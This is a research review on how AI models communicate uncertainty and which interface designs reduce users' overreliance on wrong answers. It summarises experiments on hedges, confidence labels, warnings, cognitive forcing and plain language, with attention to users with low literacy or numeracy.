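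It is hard to say whether OpenAI's models are improving. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that were too easy or publicly available and added new ones, so the rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect the change in questions rather than the model.

### Do hedges change what people do?

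Kim, Liao and colleagues ran an early experiment on this, published in 2024 as *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They asked 404 people medical questions, and some participants could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. Hedges in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Participants also gave more right answers, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong ones. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that chance could explain. (Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment as finding no improvement in accuracy, which conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own summary.)

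Poelitz and colleagues tested whether it matters which answers the AI hedges. In their puzzle task, a person sees a pattern of four pieces and describes each one to an AI. The AI sees 24 pieces but not the pattern, so "the pink spiral piece" may fit more than one of them. The message "can cut half??" was ambiguous in the same way, because the assistant couldn't tell which tablet the woman meant.

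The models rarely asked which piece the person wanted. GPT-4.1 asked after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. Instead, they often repeated the person's vague description when reporting a move, which sounded reassuring but did not show which piece they had chosen.

In September 2026, the researchers reported an experiment in which 210 people read recorded exchanges from this task. Only about 36% of the AI's moves in these exchanges were right. After each move, participants judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They also said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

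Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| With an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
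| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

People who read the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description helped considerably because participants could compare it with the piece they had asked for, and it didn't make the AI sound less confident. An assistant that replied "You can split an ordinary tablet, but not a slow-release one" would give the woman a similar chance to notice the problem, if she understood the reply.

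In the third version, the researchers, who knew the right answers, added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. Acceptance of those moves fell to 34%, from 59% with the description alone. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Participants in this group judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

A real assistant has no answer key, so the fourth version placed hedges where the model's stated uncertainty was high. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%.

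| Type of move | Accepted with description alone | Accepted with the model's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The fall from 57% to 41% was not statistically significant. The fall from 87% to 49% is much larger, but it comes from only 13 moves and the researchers did not test it separately. It suggests that a hedge on a right answer can lead people to reject it. The slight rise for wrong moves without a hedge could be noise, but we would also expect it if people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

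The hedges had a precision of 69%, meaning that 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. By Bayes' rule, a hedge should have raised the odds that a move was wrong by a factor of only about 1.25, from 64/36 to 29/13. Participants could not have known this, and they treated the hedges as much stronger evidence than they were. The model's stated confidence on these moves had an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

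Hedges based on a better signal might work better. Methods like Liu and colleagues', which train models to report their internal confidence, could help, but only if that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### When people can act on a hedge

Even a well-placed hedge may not help people who can't find the right answer themselves, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence. But their decisions did not improve, because they and the AI struggled with the same cases.

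The woman with the tablets can look at the box, which the assistant can't see, just as the people in the puzzle experiment could see a pattern that the AI couldn't. Saying only "I'm not sure" wouldn't prompt her to check the box, but she would know to look if the assistant said, "I'm not sure which kind you have. Does the box say slow-release?" She could answer that question with one word.

Participants also had an easy way to respond, since they could choose an action from a short list. In an ordinary chat, a user who sees a hedge has to type a better question, which less articulate users find hard. They may understand that the answer is uncertain but follow it anyway.

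The experiment can't show how often this happens. Poelitz and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers who reported no language-related or cognitive impairments. Participants also said what they would do with someone else's puzzle, so they had little reason to worry about getting it wrong.

### Noticing the hedge

Participants in the puzzle experiment noticed the hedges. When a wrong move came with a hedge, they rated the AI's confidence about 50 points lower on a 100-point scale. But the messages were short, averaging under 40 words. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment with medical advice, people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its phrasing was tentative.

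A weak reader could easily miss a hedge in a long answer. Someone who picks out the main words of "This tablet may in some cases be suitable for splitting" will read only "tablet", "suitable" and "splitting". If such readers noticed half of the hedges and responded to those as strongly as the puzzle participants did, the 25-point fall in acceptance of wrong moves would shrink to about 12 points. The figure of half is only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how often people with low literacy notice hedges in an assistant's answers.

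Weak readers might also need a different style of hedge from the one fluent readers prefer. A short sentence that always appears in the same place, such as "I am not sure about this", is probably easier for them to recognise than a new phrase every time, although Liu and colleagues treat repetition as a fault and variety as an advantage.

### What "likely" means to different readers

Readers who do notice a hedge may disagree about what it means. Tao and colleagues paid online workers to rate the confidence of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. They kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 ratings that fell within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave to sentences of the same intended strength. Some of the discarded ratings came from workers who ignored the instructions, such as those who gave 100 to a refusal to answer, so the number discarded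 overstates real disagreement. Even so, it suggests that models shouldn't rely on everyone reading a hedge the same way.

Experts and the public also consistently differ in how they interpret such phrases, as with "rare" side effects. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found a related pattern when it tested phrases from UN climate panel reports in 24 countries and 17 languages. People interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean less likely and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. Adding the numerical range next to each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones and made them more similar across languages.

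That study compared languages and did not test people reading in a second language, who face extra problems. "May" can express permission or possibility, so "this tablet may be split" could mean that splitting is allowed or that the tablet might break. "You should be fine" is a prediction, but people more often use "should" to give advice. A reader who knows only the more common meaning of each word could mistake an uncertain answer for an instruction.

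### Words, percentages and frequencies

Numbers avoid some of these problems but can cause others for people with low *numeracy*, who struggle to understand and use numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites work by Spiegelhalter and colleagues, according to which these readers often misinterpret numerical probabilities. Words are easier to grasp intuitively, but people differ more in what they take them to mean, so someone may misunderstand a vague word and still find it clear.

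Even people who are comfortable with numbers can misread a percentage, because they often aren't told what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In the four European cities, people preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the day.

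A user could misread "I am 70% sure you can split this tablet" as meaning that 70% of tablets can be split, or that splitting is 70% safe. The assistant can make its meaning explicit with a frequency, such as "When I answer questions like this, I am right about 7 times out of 10." That wording is longer, though, and the user still has to decide whether their own question is typical.

Percentages are sometimes easier to understand than frequencies. In *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (2011), Woloshin and Schwartz randomly assigned nearly 3,000 American adults to see the effects of drugs in different formats. Participants understood percentages slightly better than frequencies out of 1,000. The result may not carry over to an assistant's confidence in its own answer, which is a less familiar idea than the effects of a drug.

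The number also has to be accurate. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to state its confidence as a number, it had a calibration error of about 0.3 on each of three sets of questions, meaning its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. A figure like "85%" from such a model would look more precise than it is, and less numerate readers would probably find it hardest to question.

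Budescu and colleagues' results suggest that a plain word with a number beside it is a reasonable choice for most readers. Someone who finds numbers difficult can use the word, and the number limits how far others can misread it. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in assistants' answers to people with low literacy or numeracy. For someone deciding whether to cut a tablet, any of these formats may be less useful than a direct instruction such as "Don't cut it until you have asked a pharmacist."

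### Does stated doubt cause worry or distrust?

The best general evidence suggests that an assistant that admits doubt will lose only a little of its users' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain.

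Participants recognised the uncertainty when told about it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. The fall came mainly from uncertainty expressed in words, while a numerical range reduced trust little. This is a problem for less numerate users, because the format that best preserves trust is the one they are most likely to misread.

These were published figures from official sources, and people may react differently to uncertainty about their own health. Han, Klein and colleagues (2011) gave adults aged 40 and over imaginary estimates of their personal risk of bowel cancer, either as a single number or as a range. Those who saw a range worried more about cancer, especially if they were not generally optimistic. In the first experiment, the range increased worry more when it was presented as text than as a picture, but this difference did not appear in a second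 experiment with improved versions of both.

Some extra worry is useful if it leads a person to check a doubtful answer, but harmful if it leads them to stop taking tablets they need. Neither group of researchers studied people already in distress, so it is unclear which response is more common among frightened users.

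## Which changes to the interface reduce unwarranted deference, and for whom?

Warnings, confidence labels and enforced pauses can make people trust an AI less or accept fewer of its wrong answers, but the evidence comes mostly from educated people who read English well. None of the main experiments specifically recruited people with low literacy, with a language impairment or in distress. Many of the changes also require users to read more, think harder or write more, which less articulate users may find difficult.

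A useful change lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Lowering trust in all answers equally doesn't do this. If a warning led the woman with the blood-pressure tablets to ignore a correct reply telling her to swallow them whole, the warning would have done harm.

### Warnings

Chatbots often display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". In an experiment on health warnings, Zhou and colleagues compared this line with a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Of the 500 participants, 384 saw cards before reading five sample chats, and 116 saw only the usual line below the chats.

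The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 (d = −0.45). Cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

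The cards lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI. Without the cards, this group trusted AI most. People who knew more about AI were more confident about when to use it if they had seen the cards, but people who dislike effortful thinking were less confident if they had. These results come from at least ten exploratory comparisons. Only the link between knowledge of AI and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

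Zhou and colleagues measured trust, not whether people rejected wrong answers. The cards also require a lot of reading. Their wording came from academic classifications of risk, and the researchers acknowledge that people without a technical background may find it hard to understand. Paid participants worked through the cards, but someone with an urgent question might close them. A short instruction such as "Ask a pharmacist before you cut a tablet" would need less reading and tell the user what to do. The researchers suggest something similar but did not test it.

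### Labels for confidence and sources

Labels on individual answers might help users see which ones to doubt, which a general warning can't do. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers tested were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

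Some answers had no label. Others came with a high or low confidence rating in words, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or those icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

Among people who saw a confidence signal, those who saw a high one rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for a low one. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The signal therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and its effect did not detectably depend on whether the answer was right. A high-confidence signal on a wrong answer would roughly cancel out any doubt the error raised.

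The differences between label designs were small, and labelled answers often got similar ratings to unlabelled ones. The effect of the design on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, but users outside an experiment rarely get that feedback.

The researchers also interviewed eight AI users, who interpreted confidence scores differently. Some took a score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified." A user who believes this has less reason to check the answer, even if the score is well calibrated.

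### Marks on words and reasoning steps

More detailed marks could show people which part of an answer to doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a bar showing one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model's confidence was lower.

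| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading made people agree with the AI more, by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so they deferred more without getting better at spotting errors. Perhaps the unshaded words reassured them. The differences in accuracy between the four groups could all be due to chance.

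The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Checking less did not measurably lower their accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard that checking often didn't help. It would do more harm to a user who could settle the question by looking at a box of tablets.

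The three displays differed in format and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain these results. The researchers required participants to have a degree, but some still found the shading distracting and called it "visual noise". A diagram of linked arguments would probably be even harder for a weak reader.

Shading also can't mark an omission. The reply about the blood-pressure tablets was misleading because it never mentioned slow-release tablets, so there was no doubtful word to shade.

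### Showing how much evidence supports an answer

Instead of the model's own confidence, an interface can show how much outside evidence supports a text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* proposes a score for this called *provenance density*. A program splits the text into separate claims, searches the web for each one and gives every source a weight. It also has the model answer the same question five times and checks the answers for contradictions. The score is

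$$D=(1-P)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{s}w_{s,c}\Bigr)^{1.2}\right)$$

Here $w_{s,c}$ is the weight of source $s$ for claim $c$, and $P$ is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. The tanh function keeps the score below 1. A source's weight is its reputation multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords that the source contains. A government page has a reputation of 1, so its weight is 1 if it contains all the keywords but only 0.125 if it contains half.

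Suppose a text makes three claims, each supported by two sources with a weight of 1. If the model's answers never contradict each other, the score is about 0.88. If four of the ten pairs of answers contradict each other, the score falls to about 0.53.

The 81 participants in the user study saw an idealised version of the score, which was always high for true texts and zero for false ones. It appeared in a sidebar with a count of verified claims, such as "5/5". Participants rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10. They couldn't tell true texts from false ones without a signal.

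| Signal | False texts | True texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Idealised evidence score | 3.93 | 8.08 |

The evidence score produced a gap of 4.15 points between the ratings of true and false texts. But not every topic appeared under every condition. For example, the false text with an evidence score was always about matcha, while false texts without any signal were about matcha or silk. Some of the differences may come from the topics. Topic might also explain why true texts got higher ratings with a "Made with AI" label than without one, a result that conflicts with the researchers' argument that such labels penalise accurate content.

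The real score performed far worse than the idealised one. In a test on 200 answers, 41 of them wrong, it had an AUC of 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. The web evidence alone did no better than chance, partly because many web pages repeat popular misconceptions.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the sidebar could show only "high" or "zero" and was equally accurate for true and false texts. An AUC of 0.535 would then mean that it was right 53.5% of the time. If readers went entirely by the sidebar, the average gap between true and false texts would shrink to

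$$(0.535-0.465)\times 4.15\approx 0.29$$

A coloured sidebar requires little reading, so it could help people who can't assess the text themselves. But they would be least able to notice when the sidebar was wrong. Even an accurate check of each claim might not have helped the woman with the tablets. Many ordinary tablets split safely, so a program could easily find support for the claim that people can split tablets with a pill cutter.

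### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the experiment that much of the later work on AI advice builds on. They analysed data from 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

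The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion with explanation | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the researchers counted the replacement as well as the original ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

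Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Participants got the full answer right 33% of the time with forcing and 35% with ordinary explanations. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the AI was right, participants' accuracy fell from roughly 46% with ordinary explanations to 41% with forcing. This imprecise estimate suggests that forcing may lead people to reject some good advice too.

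Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their accuracy on the full answer from 2% to 11%. The others' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

The other measures show less of a difference. With forcing, the high group found the right ingredient 21 points more often and the low group 17 points more often. Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group (from 77% to 57%) and 13 in the low group (from 50% to 37%). Each of these percentages has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so the 7-point difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

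Two studies suggest that interface changes meant to reduce overreliance on AI help people more if they have a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) gave people partial explanations, so that they had to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

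Need for cognition isn't a measure of articulacy, so these results don't show that cognitive forcing fails less articulate users. Buçinca and colleagues' sample also included few people with little schooling. About 86% of those who reported their education had a college degree or were studying for one.

Some kinds of forcing demand skills that less articulate users lack. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six designs with 24 people who used a chatbot for short writing tasks. The table's last column is an inference, because the researchers did not study the people it describes.

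| Design | What the user has to do | Who might struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply, which is about half as long at most | People who find writing hard |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | People who find writing hard |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys to see the reply | People who can use only one hand, as after some strokes |
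| Timer Lockout | Read the reply in 15-second intervals | Slow readers |
| Less is More | Manage with one sentence at a time | People who find it hard to ask for more |
| Elenchus | Work from the chatbot's questions instead of answers | People who find it hard to explain themselves |

All six designs increased workload and the time people took, and made people feel more ownership of what they wrote. The experiment did not test whether people rejected more wrong advice. The first design would have blocked the message "can cut half??". People might also stop using a system like this. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that users typically abandon consumer applications that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions.

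A gentler version could ask "What do you think the answer is?" and offer buttons for "yes", "no" and "not sure". This might prompt the woman to recall the pharmacist's warning before she read the reply. But a person with chest pain shouldn't have to answer a question or wait before learning that they need an ambulance.

Making an answer easier to check may work better than making people think harder about it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. "Look for 'slow-release' on the box" is an easy check because it takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on following a medical argument.

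### Telling people how well a system performs

If people knew how accurate a system was, they could rely on its record instead of its style. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* tested whether people respond to such information. In one of its two experiments, 340 Americans compared pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight ways, including how often the app was right.

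Participants with high reading health literacy were 22 percentage points more likely to trust a high-performing app than a low-performing one. Among those with low reading health literacy, the difference was 11 points. For willingness to use the app, the differences were 21 and 8 points. The low-literacy group therefore distinguished less between good and poor apps. They may have found the performance figures hard to understand, or cared more about something else on the label.

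Responding too little to an app's performance is a different problem from trusting apps too much. Two groups could trust the apps equally on average, but the group that responded less to performance would choose the worse app more often. Publishing accuracy figures might then widen the gap between strong and weak readers, even if it helped both.

Only four of the 328 people who reported their education had not gone beyond high school, so "low" literacy here means low for a well-educated sample. The gap might be wider among adults who struggle with everyday reading. The labels were also for a device that does one task, and an assistant that answers questions about everything has no single accuracy figure to put on a label.

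### Does plain language help?

Plain language is the most obvious help for people who find an answer hard to read. In the earlier illustration, a weak reader had less than a 2% chance of understanding all six sentences of a reply. If plainer wording raised the chance of understanding each sentence from 50% to 80%, the chance of understanding all six would rise to about 26% (0.8⁶).

But plain wording can make people too sure of themselves. Scharrer and colleagues found that lay readers of simpler science texts agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgement of them, which they call the *easiness effect*. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), they argue that popular science writing leads people to underrate how much they depend on experts. Someone who understands every word of a reply such as "you can cut it in half" may feel able to judge it, but understanding the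 words doesn't tell them whether it is true.

Whether plain language does more good than harm depends partly on how often the assistant is right. Suppose plain language leads users to accept 80% of answers instead of 60%, whether or not the answers are right. If the assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, users will accept 18 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. If users ask incomplete questions and the assistant answers only 48 correctly, as in Sadi and colleagues' tests, they will accept about 10 more of each.

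These invented acceptance rates assume that plain wording doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Plain wording might help, especially if the answer clearly states its exceptions. "Do not cut slow-release tablets" is both plain and cautious. Simplifying an answer is dangerous when it drops the exceptions, and an assistant limited to one sentence might well drop them.

Scharrer and colleagues did not test chatbot users with low literacy. Plain wording could improve these readers' understanding more than other people's, because they can't follow so much of what is written in difficult prose. The ease of reading could also influence them more. To compare the two effects, researchers would need to give weak readers right and wrong answers in both plain and difficult wording, then measure what they understood and what they accepted.

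### Options that demand less

The experiments on warnings, marks and forcing did not test reading answers aloud. Hearing answers could help people who read poorly but understand speech well, though not people whose aphasia also affects listening. However, a voice may encourage unwarranted deference. Listeners in the courtroom experiments thought witnesses who spoke without hesitating were more competent, and a computer voice needn't hesitate. Spoken answers should also be easy to replay, because listeners can't glance back at a sentence they missed.

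Buttons such as "I don't understand" and "That's not what I meant" could replace some typing and let users object with one tap, but they address different problems. If a user taps "I don't understand", the assistant might explain the same wrong advice more simply, making it more convincing. If the user taps "That's not what I meant", the assistant could ask what kind of tablet they have and show pictures of the possible packages. Neither button would have quite suited the woman, who understood the advice but remembered hearing something different. She needed a button such as "Someone told me not to".

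People in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment chose their response from a short list, but every version included the list, so the results don't show whether it reduced deference. Mao and colleagues' picture tool let people with aphasia answer "yes" or "no", but answering "no" led to more work. An objection button will get little use if pressing it starts a long series of questions. The assistant also has to avoid repeating its answer more confidently, or users who doubt themselves may give in.

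Ibrahim and colleagues propose that an assistant could also help people phrase their questions by completing them as they type. If the woman typed "can cut half", it might offer "Can I cut a slow-release tablet in half?" and "Can I cut an ordinary tablet in half?" Choosing between them would supply the missing detail. But suggestions can also lead people to ask something they didn't mean, so users would need an equally easy way to say that none of them fits.

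Clinicians often ask patients to restate advice in their own words, a method they call *teach-back*. An assistant giving advice about medication could ask "What will you do with the tablet?", which would be more informative than "Does that make sense?" The answer could reveal that the user had missed an exception, such as "unless it is slow-release". Teach-back would not catch wrong advice, since a user could repeat it perfectly. It also requires the verbal skill that less articulate users lack, unless they can answer by choosing a picture.

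Of these options, only referral to a person brings in someone who might know the right answer. The smartwatch experiment provides some indirect evidence that people value this. Stating that the user's own health care provider had verified the results raised trust by 15.5 points and willingness to use the app by 17.9. The researchers reported no difference in this effect between strong and weak readers, although the effect of performance did differ. But the experiment tested a statement about a provider, not an actual referral, and if nobody checks the results, the statement only gives the app more unearned authority.

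Zhou and colleagues also suggest that interfaces could tell people when they need a professional, but did not test this. People can easily read "Ask your pharmacist" and still find it hard to do. The woman would have to ring or visit the pharmacy and explain the problem, after failing to explain it to a chatbot without any time pressure. The assistant could make this easier by writing a note for her to show at the counter with the box of tablets: "I find these tablets hard to swallow. Can I cut them?"
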